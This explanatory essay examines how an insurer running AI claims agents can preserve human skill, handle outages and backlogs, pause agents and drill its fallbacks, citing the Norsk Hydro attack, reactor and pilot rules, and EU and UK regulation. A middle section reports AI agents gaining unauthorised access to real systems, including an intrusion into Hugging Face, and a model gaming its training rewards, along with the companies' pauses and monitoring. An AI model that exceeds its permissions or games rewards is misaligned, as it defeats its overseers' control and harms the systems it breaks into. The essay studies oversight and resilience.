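The event that stops the checker may also cause errors, whereas Gan and Gan assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. When the computer system in a London hospital's critical care unit failed unexpectedly, staff had to move prescriptions onto paper. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, reported 26 medication errors and one missing allergy record among 47 patients. They gave no error rate for normal days, so it is unknown how many of these errors the failure caused, but copying charts by hand is an obvious new source of mistakes.

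This assumption strongly affects the comparison between checkers. The averages above imply that if errors were more than about 2.7 times as common during failures, the organisation with the best checker would miss more errors overall than the one with the weakest, assuming neither changed its policy. Fraudsters could cause such an increase by waiting for an outage to send forged invoices. A guaranteed minimum would still hold, because it applies to each error, but missing half of a much larger number of errors may be more than the insurer can tolerate.

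The model also uses a single number for skill. The insurer's staff might be excellent at car claims and hopeless at fire claims, and an average would hide this. Gan and Gan suggest treating each skill as a separate task with its own target, rate of loss and training time. Their example is the machine-learning conference ICLR, which more than doubled its list of reviewers between 2024 and 2025. Submissions rose by 60%, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%. A count of everyone involved in checking would not have shown the shortage of area chairs. d′ also doesn't measure speed, so 20 people with a high d′ could still be far too few for 400 claims a day.

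Adding the squares of d′ is correct only if the people's evidence and the checker's are independent. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) notes that their combined sensitivity depends on how correlated their evidence is. If two equally sensitive sources have a correlation of 0.5, their combined d′ squared is 1.33 times that of one alone, rather than double.

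People may also use the evidence badly. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that motivating people to oversee an AI system becomes harder and costlier as the system becomes more reliable. A firm could therefore pay for enough skill but have staff who don't use it.

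In the model, every failure is noticed. In a silent failure, the checker keeps approving claims and staff keep trusting it, so detection could be even worse than in the simulation. Gan and Gan recommend regularly scoring the checker on new cases with known answers, since a fall in its d′ would reveal the problem. The reserve is useful only once the failure has been noticed.

The model generously assumes that managers foresee exactly how skill will fade. This makes the result more troubling, because they run down the reserve without being careless or misinformed. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. A manager who fully anticipates the loss of skill may still adopt AI that leaves workers less productive in the long run, because the gains come first. This happens more often when managers are more impatient.

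Managers who watch only output may not see a loss of human skill coming. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a whole firm whose managers look three years ahead. In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035, but by 2035 its capacity for work that AI can't do has fallen by about 41%.

Skill may not fade as smoothly as Gan and Gan assume, either. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models people's ability as collapsing abruptly once AI's capability passes a threshold of about 0.85 on the model's scale. In its simulations, requiring people to do 20% of the work themselves preserved 92% more ability than the baseline. The threshold is still a hypothesis, and the 20% figure comes from one set of simulations, so the insurer shouldn't adopt that figure as a rule. But if such thresholds exist, cutting practice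 gradually would be riskier than it looks.

### When a small reserve is enough

An organisation needs little human skill in reserve if something else can protect it in time. Suppose the insurer wants to find 90% of wrong claims at a 5% false-alarm rate when its main checker is down. Without help, its staff need a skill of 8.31. A second checker as good as the middle one adds 6.25, so the staff then need only 2.06. This works only if the second checker makes different mistakes and stays up when the first one fails.

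Waiting can also substitute for reserve skill. If the insurer can safely hold routine payments until the checker returns, it doesn't need anyone to judge them. It could also stop a service for a few days, or arrange for outside claims handlers who can start before the next important decision. Gan and Gan accept that the right reserve may then be zero, and nothing in their model justifies keeping people involved for its own sake.

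This suggests that the insurer should keep different reserves for different work. Staff who approve a hotel room after a fire need to confirm that the customer has a policy and the price is below a cap, so they have little skill to maintain. Staff who handle routine claims need enough skill for a failure that lasts longer than five working days. The insurer needs its largest reserve for judging whether a rejection was fair, because that skill takes the longest to rebuild and no second model can take responsibility for the answer.

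## What happens when the agents stop and people must take over?

Claims handlers who have kept their skills may still be unable to take over from the agents. They also need enough colleagues to handle the volume of claims, a record of what the agents have already done, and access to the files and the bank. An outage can leave them without any of these.

### The backlog

Suppose the insurer has grown, and its agents now settle 1,000 claims a day, which is as many as arrive. Each of its 20 staff can settle about 15 a day by hand, or 300 between them. If the agents stop for three days, the number of claims left waiting is:

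3 × (1,000 − 300) = 2,100

Once the agents are working again, they have 1,000 new claims to settle every day. If they can settle 1,100, they clear only 100 a day from the backlog and need 21 days to finish it. If the staff keep settling 300 a day by hand, the backlog falls by 400 a day and is gone in about five days. If the agents could settle only 1,000 a day, they would never clear the backlog without help.

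| Arrangement | Claims waiting after three days | Days to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents return at 1,100 a day, staff stop helping | 2,100 | 21 |
| Agents return at 1,100 a day, staff keep helping | 2,100 | About 5 |
| Agents return at 1,200 a day, staff stop helping | 2,100 | 10.5 |
| Staff work twice as fast during the stoppage, then stop helping; agents return at 1,100 a day | 1,200 | 12 |

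The firm would therefore benefit more from a little extra capacity from its AI supplier after the outage than from staff working twice as fast during it. But it may not get that capacity if the supplier's other customers are clearing backlogs in the same week.

The order in which people handle claims also affects how long customers wait. If everyone takes the oldest claim first, no customer waits much more than two working days, and the insurer keeps its promise to pay routine claims within five. The stoppage would have to last just over seven working days to break that promise. If everyone takes the newest first, some customers could wait 24 days.

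These figures are optimistic. Disputes and unusual claims pile up while the staff do the agents' work. Someone also has to take over the reading agent's job of sorting claims, to pick out the emergencies, which can't wait. If the staff are out of practice and settle only 10 claims a day each, 2,400 claims will be waiting after three days.

### Half-finished work and missing tools

When the agents stop, some claims will be partly processed. If the agents handle 100 claims an hour and each takes half an hour from reading to payment, about 50 are in progress at any moment. The deciding agent may have approved a claim that the paying agent has not yet paid, or the paying agent may have sent the money without recording it. Staff who take over could pay a claim twice if they restart it, or leave a customer unpaid if they wrongly assume the money was sent.

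Fifty claims is far fewer than 2,100, but staff have to know which 50 they are. They can find out only if the agents recorded each step somewhere staff can still read. Staff also need to know what the agents told customers, such as which invoices they asked for. When the agents return, they need a record of what people did by hand.

The tools for ending an outage may depend on the service that failed. In Virtualization Review's *Cloud Resilience Expert*, the IT analyst Greg Schulz warns small IT departments that cut staff because an AI assistant handles their troubleshooting. A failure in anything the assistant depends on can leave the people who are supposed to repair it unable to do so. Schulz was speaking at an event sponsored by Veeam, which sells backup software, but the insurer does have this problem. Its fourth agent maintains the claims software and runs on the same model as the others,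 so it can't help engineers switch to the backup model when the usual one is down.

The fourth agent might also cause a stoppage by making a bad change to the software. The engineers would then have to undo code that none of them wrote, perhaps without the agent that could explain it. The article recommends keeping recovery instructions, contact lists and system settings outside the AI service. A copy on a shared drive won't help if staff reach the drive through the login system that has failed.

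### Norsk Hydro, 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees, had to work without most of its computers after a cyberattack in March 2019. Hackers had got in through an infected email attachment three months earlier. According to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, their software disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs and changed the password of every administrator account. To stop the damage spreading, a worker in Hungary then took the whole network offline, which also cut off email, payroll and the company's website.

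Some parts of Hydro coped much better than others. Its smelters switched to manual operation, while several plants that press hot metal into shapes had to shut down, according to Moody's. BTW Media, drawing on Hydro's updates, reports that the energy and bauxite businesses ran normally early on and that the division making shaped products suffered most.

That division's plant at Cressona in Pennsylvania still had its furnaces and skilled workers but had lost its customers' orders. Software normally recorded what each customer wanted and showed workers which of the company's 50,000 metal moulds to take off the shelf. Staff phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text or to personal email accounts. They printed the orders on old computers from a storeroom, and salespeople who had no sales work put on safety gear and carried the paper to the factory floor.

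Payroll needed a cruder solution because banks refused to connect to Hydro's systems and 5,000 employees in Brazil were due their wages in two days. The chief information officer, Jo De Vliegher, reused the previous month's payments after removing people who had left, and judged the result "about 90% accurate". An insurer could do the same for customers who receive regular payments, but not for new claims.

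Retired employees supplied some of the knowledge of the paper system. Microsoft, whose security team helped with the recovery, reports that they volunteered to return. At Magnor, near Oslo, they helped print and sort orders. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* reports that a sales manager in Belgium had happened to print a plant's entire order book just hours before the company identified the attack, and staff built a complete manual system from it. A team in Hamburg relied on a list of 16,000 spare parts that it had printed months earlier as part of its emergency plan.

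By 5 April, 17 days after the attack, most production was at or near normal, but billing and invoicing were still delayed, according to Claims Journal's *Norsk Hydro’s Production Near Normal after Cyber Attack* (2019). Three weeks after the attack, the company had only four working PCs in the United States. Not counting customers' losses, the attack cost over $60 million according to BloombergQuint, of which insurance had paid $3.6 million by then, and nearly $71 million according to Microsoft.

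Hydro had two advantages that the insurer may lack. Its workers had kept making aluminium every day, so they needed information more than practice, and some of its pensioners remembered the old way of working. The insurer could probably still find retired claims handlers today, but in 20 years its pensioners may only ever have supervised agents.

De Vliegher also gave much of the credit to employees who worked overtime and changed jobs without complaint, and said an attack like this would be "lethal" to a company whose employees were unwilling to do so.

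### Will people work without AI, and how much do they get done?

Programmers have become less willing to work without AI. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment on how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Each programmer listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reported in February that more programmers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment to avoid having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

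METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably explains some of the refusals. The programmers had a median of 10 years' experience, so most could presumably still do the work by hand. One compared doing so to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. An employer can insist that staff work by hand in an emergency, but these programmers disliked doing even a few tasks that way, although they had chosen the tasks themselves and were paid for them.

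*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put off or dropped tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing, and often underestimated how long work would take. Some were reluctant to ask other people for help, though two who did found it more useful than AI. Participants also said they understood their work better when they did it themselves.

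Six of the ten were students, and all of them knew they could have their tools back after four days. One said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week. The study is too small to show how common these reactions are, but the misjudged pace is a warning. If the insurer's managers promise customers payment dates based on how many claims staff think they can settle by hand, the dates may be too early.

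Most accounts of work stopping during the 2026 outages are anecdotes. After Claude failed on 24 February, NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* collected posts from people who said they couldn't continue without it. The 90% figure was a joke by Yuchen Jin, a start-up founder, who added that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. Nobody measured how much work stopped. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026), a study of online reactions to a 2024 ChatGPT outage, likewise describes people's frustration, jokes and ways of coping rather than their output.

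Better measurements exist for Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, using the daily records of over 36,000 people on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Over the first four working days of the ban, experienced programmers' overall output hardly changed, though they completed slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to record any output on the first two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

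The result depends on what counts as output. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, counted only software releases and found that they fell in the first two working days.

The result may also depend on how long the researchers watched. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered the whole ban, using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. Coding activity in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries, and programmers' use of languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effect, because software projects go through long cycles of design, coding and testing. The two papers also used different comparison countries and measures, so the length of observation may not fully explain their different results.

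Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is now mainly of historical interest, because ChatGPT then answered questions and wrote pieces of code while people still ran the projects. Italians could also use other AI tools, including GitHub's Copilot, or get round the block with software that hid their location. The insurer's agents do whole jobs, so if they stopped, its output would fall by 70%, from 1,000 claims a day to 300. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the outages of 2026.

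### The cost of switching agents off

A firm may also have to stop its agents on purpose, because they have begun to make harmful mistakes or exceed their permissions. Being able to stop them is of limited use if the firm can't work without them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. By that definition, an insurer that can stop its agents but then can't pay its customers has lost some control of its business.

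Suppose a supervisor suspects that the agents are approving forged invoices. If the suspicion is right, letting them run for another day will cost £200,000. Stopping them for the day will cost £60,000 in overtime, delays and complaints. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the supervisor is right is greater than:

60,000 ÷ 200,000 = 30%

If the insurer had enough trained staff that a day's stoppage cost only £10,000, the threshold would be 5%. A firm with a poor fallback therefore has a sound financial reason to keep its agents running while it waits for more evidence. Its managers may wait longer than the calculation justifies, because the cost of stopping is certain and they will have to explain it the same day, while the fraud is only a suspicion.

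### How the AI companies stopped some of their own work

Anthropic and OpenAI are good places to study this problem because their own agents write most of their code. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

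Some engineers worried about losing skills. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by using it. One engineer worried less about working without Claude than about being unable to oversee it safely. Some did tasks by hand to maintain their skills. Another engineer admitted to losing skills but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". A colleague doubted that programming would ever return to the old way.

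Engineers may be able to relearn skills they once had, as the Finnish accountants did. But the accountants took about two years, and an engineer may have only minutes to decide whether to stop a misbehaving agent. The survey can't establish how much skill anyone had lost, because Anthropic tested nobody and the responses weren't anonymous. It also predates the company's current models, which need less help.

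Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a separate test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company then paused outside organisations' security tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, with new software that blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person.

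Anthropic expanded its monitoring of the agents its engineers use every day but did not announce any halt to them. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had earlier seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping development.

OpenAI's stoppage affected more of its daily research. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in its research computing clusters wherever the models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then examined each research project before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of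 cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

These pauses are evidence that a company can stop valuable work when it thinks the danger is serious enough. They are weaker evidence that it would stop the agents that write its code. Training and tests bring in revenue later, when the company releases a model, whereas stopping the coding agents would slow almost every team at once. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that companies are also under pressure to keep going because customers may leave for a competitor's more capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed predictable rules instead of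 ad hoc decisions.

OpenAI has adopted one such rule for its own monitoring. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes delay less likely because the teams need evidence to keep the agent running, rather than to stop it. False alarms will also interrupt good work more often, so the rule suits a firm only if short stoppages do little harm.

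### Stopping only part of the work

A firm can usually stop part of its agents' work and let the rest continue. Suppose the insurer finds that its agents misread handwritten invoices, which accompany 300 of the 1,000 claims it receives each day. The staff can process all 300 by hand, so no backlog forms. If the fault affects 500 claims a day, the backlog grows by 200 a day, compared with 700 if all the agents stopped. After three days it reaches 600, which the agents can clear in six days without help once they resume the work.

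The insurer could also stop only the paying agent, which would prevent the harm that is hardest to reverse and disrupt much less work than stopping everything. The other agents would keep reading and deciding claims, and the firm would have up to five working days to investigate before it broke its promise on routine payments. If the suspicion proved false, it could release the waiting payments together. Staff would still have to make emergency payments by hand.

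The insurer could also return to the last version of its agents that worked properly, as long as the supplier still offers the model they ran on. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. An older model may be slower or pass more claims to the staff, and it may have the same fault if the cause lies in the price list or the claims database.

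Partial suspension works best when the firm knows where the fault is. If agents have been copying a bad method from a shared record, stopping one of them leaves the others using it. A firm that doesn't yet know the cause can do what OpenAI did and stop widely at first, then restore the work piece by piece. For the insurer, this would mean halting all automatic payments, having staff handle emergencies, and letting the agents resume one type of claim at a time after someone has checked a sample. To do this, the insurer needs a separate switch for each agent and each type of claim. With a single switch for everything, it can only choose between handling 1,000 claims a day with the agents and 300 without them.

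## How can an organisation make sure that its fallback works?

The insurer's plan for a long outage assumes that 20 people can settle 300 claims a day by hand, but this is a guess until they try it. In a few professions, the law requires people to practise taking over regularly, because someone could die if they failed.

### Reactor operators and airline pilots

US federal regulations (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*) require an operator at a nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. An operator who falls short can return only after 40 hours under a qualified colleague's direction, including a full tour of the plant. This resembles a practice floor, which is a required minimum of unaided work meant to maintain a skill. But the rule only counts shifts, so a quiet night spent watching automatic systems counts as much as a night when something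 broke.

Tests and exercises give operators the practice they don't get on uneventful nights. Operators must pass a practical test every year and a written examination in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. They also practise up to 27 operations and faults, depending on the plant's design. They practise twelve of these every year, including a loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years, including the failure of an automatic control system. They can use a simulator if it behaves like the plant and has a similar layout of controls.

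An airline pilot in the US must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* allows pilots to do this in an approved simulator. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* explains that pilots who miss the deadline must requalify under an examiner, in a session that includes an engine failure during takeoff and an instrument approach in the poorest conditions permitted. eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, a similar rule for smaller commercial operators, counts only takeoffs and landings made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". Neither rule covers how much of the flight between takeoff and landing the pilot flew by hand.

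The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. Officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. The FAA had encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more, but three years later it didn't know whether airlines had done so. Only two of the nine airlines that the auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

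The pilots' tests left the same gap, because pilots could take them with the automation on. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot "as soon as they can". Asking pilots about their skill wouldn't have helped much. In a 2010 study the auditors cite, 80% of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the group's average scores on different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 that the FAA's standard required. A rule due to take full effect in 2019 added training and tests in flying departures and arrivals by hand, so the tests have probably improved.

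The insurer could make the same mistake by counting the days each person spends on the claims desk. It needs to record how many claims each person settles without the agents, and to test people with the agents switched off.

### Practice for claims staff and engineers

Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three things from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. For example, each of the insurer's 20 staff could spend seven days a quarter on randomly chosen routine claims, with the agents' decisions hidden. At 15 claims a day each, they would settle 2,100 claims, about 3% of the 65,000 that arrive in a quarter. This would take 140 working days, the equivalent of two full-time employees. Anyone who missed the minimum would spend a week working beside a colleague who had met it.

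Seven days may be the right minimum for a reactor, but the insurer should treat it only as a starting point. Gan and Gan would base the minimum on the share of errors that staff need to find, however many hours that takes. The insurer should raise the minimum if test results fall, and can try a lower one if they hold steady for a year. Its engineers need a minimum too, such as finding and fixing one software fault a month without the agent that normally maintains the claims software.

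The best evidence for requiring a minimum amount of practice comes from aviation. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted how well a pilot made a precision approach by hand. It was a better predictor than total flying experience or the time since flight school. The researchers didn't assign anyone to practise, so the pilots who had flown more recently may have differed in other ways. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that experienced staff, such as a claims handler with 25 years in the job, can skip the practice.

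Planted errors test whether the practice is working. A supervisor takes old claims with known outcomes, changes a detail in some of them, and returns them to the queue. A £1,200 invoice might become £12,000, or a photograph might show the wrong car. The payment software must recognise these claims and refuse to pay them. Staff will learn very little from the exercise unless someone tells them afterwards which errors they missed.

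A test with 100 wrong claims and 100 good ones would take the insurer about 13 working days of staff time. Using 400 good claims instead of 100 would cut the margin of error in the skill score by about a third, but the test would take 33 days. Staff might also be more suspicious than usual if half the claims in a batch were wrong, so the insurer should plant a few wrong claims in ordinary work as well. Planted errors measure skill well, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. It is unproven whether they also help staff keep their skill.

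In a simulation, staff work through old claims in a copy of the claims system, where their decisions can't affect customers. The insurer already has the old claims and could replay the week of a big flood. Engineers could practise repairing faults introduced deliberately into a copy of the software. The main costs are staff time and keeping the copies up to date. According to Gan and Gan, a 2011 review of medical education found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. The insurer would need to test whether working through old claims teaches people to judge new ones, because staff in a simulation can't phone a garage to ask about a claim.

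Simulation also suits recruits, who no longer have easy claims to learn on. Airbus announced in 2014 that pilots training on its A350 would fly the first simulator session by hand, before they learned to use the automation. The insurer could have recruits settle a few hundred old claims before showing them an agent's decisions.

Rotation moves people between jobs, for example by sending two of the 20 staff from disputes to emergency claims every three months. The insurer would work more slowly while they learned, but it would no longer depend on one person who understood farm buildings. Gan and Gan describe rotation as an established response to the risks of automation, but in their account its value depends on whether people's test scores hold up. Rotating someone into a job where they watch the agents would not help them maintain or improve their ability to work unaided.

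### A drill for the insurer

All of these exercises are weakened by the fact that people know they are coming. The Inspector General's auditors cite a 2013 NASA study in which airline pilots faced abnormal events that were either scripted, as in ordinary training, or less predictable, as on a real flight. The researchers concluded that responses learned in training might not carry over well to real flights. An office may not work like a cockpit, but a drill that everyone has prepared for can't test whether anyone would notice a failure. The insurer should therefore tell staff that there will be a drill this year, but not when.

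Suppose an engineer blocks all four agents from both the usual AI model and the backup for one full working day, from 10 o'clock on an ordinary Tuesday until 10 o'clock on Wednesday. The claims database, login service and bank link keep working, because the drill tests only the loss of AI. Only the engineer and one manager know about the drill. The manager can end it at any time, and does so if an emergency claim is close to missing its two-hour limit.

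The supervisor has planted 40 wrong claims in the day's work. A copy of the agents keeps running where staff can't see it. If a staff member's decision on a real claim differs from the copy's, the supervisor reviews the claim before any money is paid. Meanwhile, the engineers have to undo a faulty change in a copy of the claims software without the agent that usually does this.

These would be reasonable limits:

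| Measure | Result that counts as failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice and call in staff | More than 30 minutes | Arranging a hotel by hand may take another 90 |
| Emergency claims | Any that wait over two hours | The firm has promised this |
| Claims settled by hand | Fewer than 286 | The firm wants to withstand an outage of seven working days |
| Planted errors found | Fewer than 26 of 40 | Staff may be missing half of all errors |
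| Good claims wrongly stopped | More than 20 of about 250 | The false-alarm rate is probably above 5% |
| Claims paid twice or lost | Any | Staff couldn't tell what the agents had finished |
| Backlog | Any left after three working days | It should take about two if staff keep helping |
| Faulty software change | Still there when the drill ends | A real fault would have lasted into a second day |

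The figure of 286 follows from the promise to pay routine claims within five working days. If staff take the oldest claims first, the longest wait is roughly the length of the outage multiplied by the share of claims they can't settle:

7 × (1 − 286 ÷ 1,000) = 5 days

The limit for planted errors allows for luck. Staff who on average find only half of all errors would be expected to find 20 of the 40. They might find 23 or 24 by luck, but they would find 26 or more only about 4% of the time.

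The drill would make about 750 customers wait a day or two longer and take a day from the staff's work on disputes. A one-day drill is too short to show whether staff could keep up the pace for seven days. One day a year is also too little practice to preserve much skill, so the drill is mainly useful for checking whether the minimum amount of practice set for staff is enough.

A blocked model produces errors on every screen, so this drill is a poor test for silent failures. To test for those, the insurer could leave the agents running, make the deciding agent approve a batch of planted claims that it should reject, and block the payments. The insurer would then measure how long it takes someone to raise the alarm. If nobody has after a week, its checks on the agents' decisions don't work.

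### When practice would hurt the customer

Staff don't need to practise unaided on work that can safely wait until the agents are back, and practising on real cases is hard to justify if the AI does the work better. In one colonoscopy trial mentioned earlier, AI raised detection by about 14 percentage points. If a doctor in that trial had switched it off for 100 examinations to stay in practice, about 14 more patients would have gone home with an undetected growth. Those patients would have benefited from the doctor's practice only if the AI later failed during one of their own examinations.

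Two of the nine airlines that the Inspector General's auditors visited reasoned the same way and discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. One of them told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. The airline's own senior managers said that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the policy left them with almost no practice on real flights.

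Simulation answers most of this objection. A doctor can look for adenomas in recorded examinations, and a claims handler can decide old claims. Under the reactor rules, operators already practise ordinary operation on real shifts and accidents in simulators. Where a simulator is poor, a person can work on a real case first and have the AI check the result before it affects the customer. The insurer could do this for every claim in its practice floor, though each would take slightly longer. Staff who know that an agent will catch their mistakes may not try as hard, so the firm would still need some tests without the AI check.

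### Why firms spend too little on it

Suppose the practice floor costs the insurer £140,000 a year, or 560 working days at £250 each. In a long outage, staff who had practised would prevent £4 million more harm than staff who had not. If the chance of such an outage is 5% a year, practice prevents £200,000 of harm a year on average, so it is worth the money.

The manager who pays for it will probably never see the benefit. The chance of going five years without a long outage is:

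0.95⁵ = 0.77, or 77%

In that case the manager has spent £700,000 with no visible result, while a colleague who cut the practice has met every budget. Gan and Gan also note that standard cost-benefit analysis of automation leaves out the loss of resilience and undocumented knowledge, so a manager using it would count the benefit of practice as zero.

The insurer may also calculate the costs and savings correctly and still decide not to pay for practice. If 70% of the harm would fall on customers, through wrongful rejections and late payments, practice saves the insurer only £60,000 a year, less than half of what it costs. In Gan and Gan's simulation with the best checker, guaranteeing that staff can find half of all errors in an outage costs a firm about 80% more if it bears only 30% of the harm than if it bears all of it. Firms therefore have more to gain from skipping practice when more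 of the harm from their mistakes falls on other people.

### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring firms to maintain human skill. Under Article 14, companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how these people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. It also doesn't specify how to check that they could manage during an outage.

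Neither article applies yet. The amending regulation, available on the EU's law website, EUR-Lex, took effect in July 2026. Under it, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. In general, a system already in use by then is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

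According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), organisations that provide or use AI systems now have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. A course on how language models work might satisfy this duty, but it wouldn't help staff settle a claim without a language model.

If the insurer does business in the EU at all, its claims agents will probably fall outside Articles 14 and 26 even in 2028, although they have replaced most of the claims department. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat AI as high-risk if it assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not for motor or home insurance. They also leave out claims handling, even for health insurance. By contrast, software that ranked applicants for a job in the claims department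 would count as high-risk.

### Rules for finance and its suppliers

Financial regulation applies to the insurer more directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires most of them to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports an important function. UK rules require insurers to set a limit on how long each important service can be disrupted and to test whether they can stay within it.

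Both regimes also let regulators oversee the suppliers themselves. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors published a first list of 19 critical technology suppliers, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain began overseeing four companies on 13 July 2026, according to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others, bringing the total to nine, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

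The cloud companies run many of the AI models that financial firms use. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a few AI suppliers could create risks for the whole financial system, especially if firms couldn't switch quickly to others. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from many countries, raised similar concerns that October. When the UK scheme began, Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, said that if thousands of firms share a provider, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* quotes similar comments from two deputy governors of the Bank of England.

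In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 53% of high-materiality systems, meaning those that matter most, contained AI from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The figure does not show how few suppliers provide that AI.

Overseeing Amazon may make a shared failure less likely, but it won't help the insurer settle claims during one. Under the UK scheme, financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans. Regulators could ask for better evidence that these plans work. For example, they could require an insurer to keep the results of its drills, just as US nuclear plants must keep each operator's test answers and results until the operator's licence comes up for renewal.
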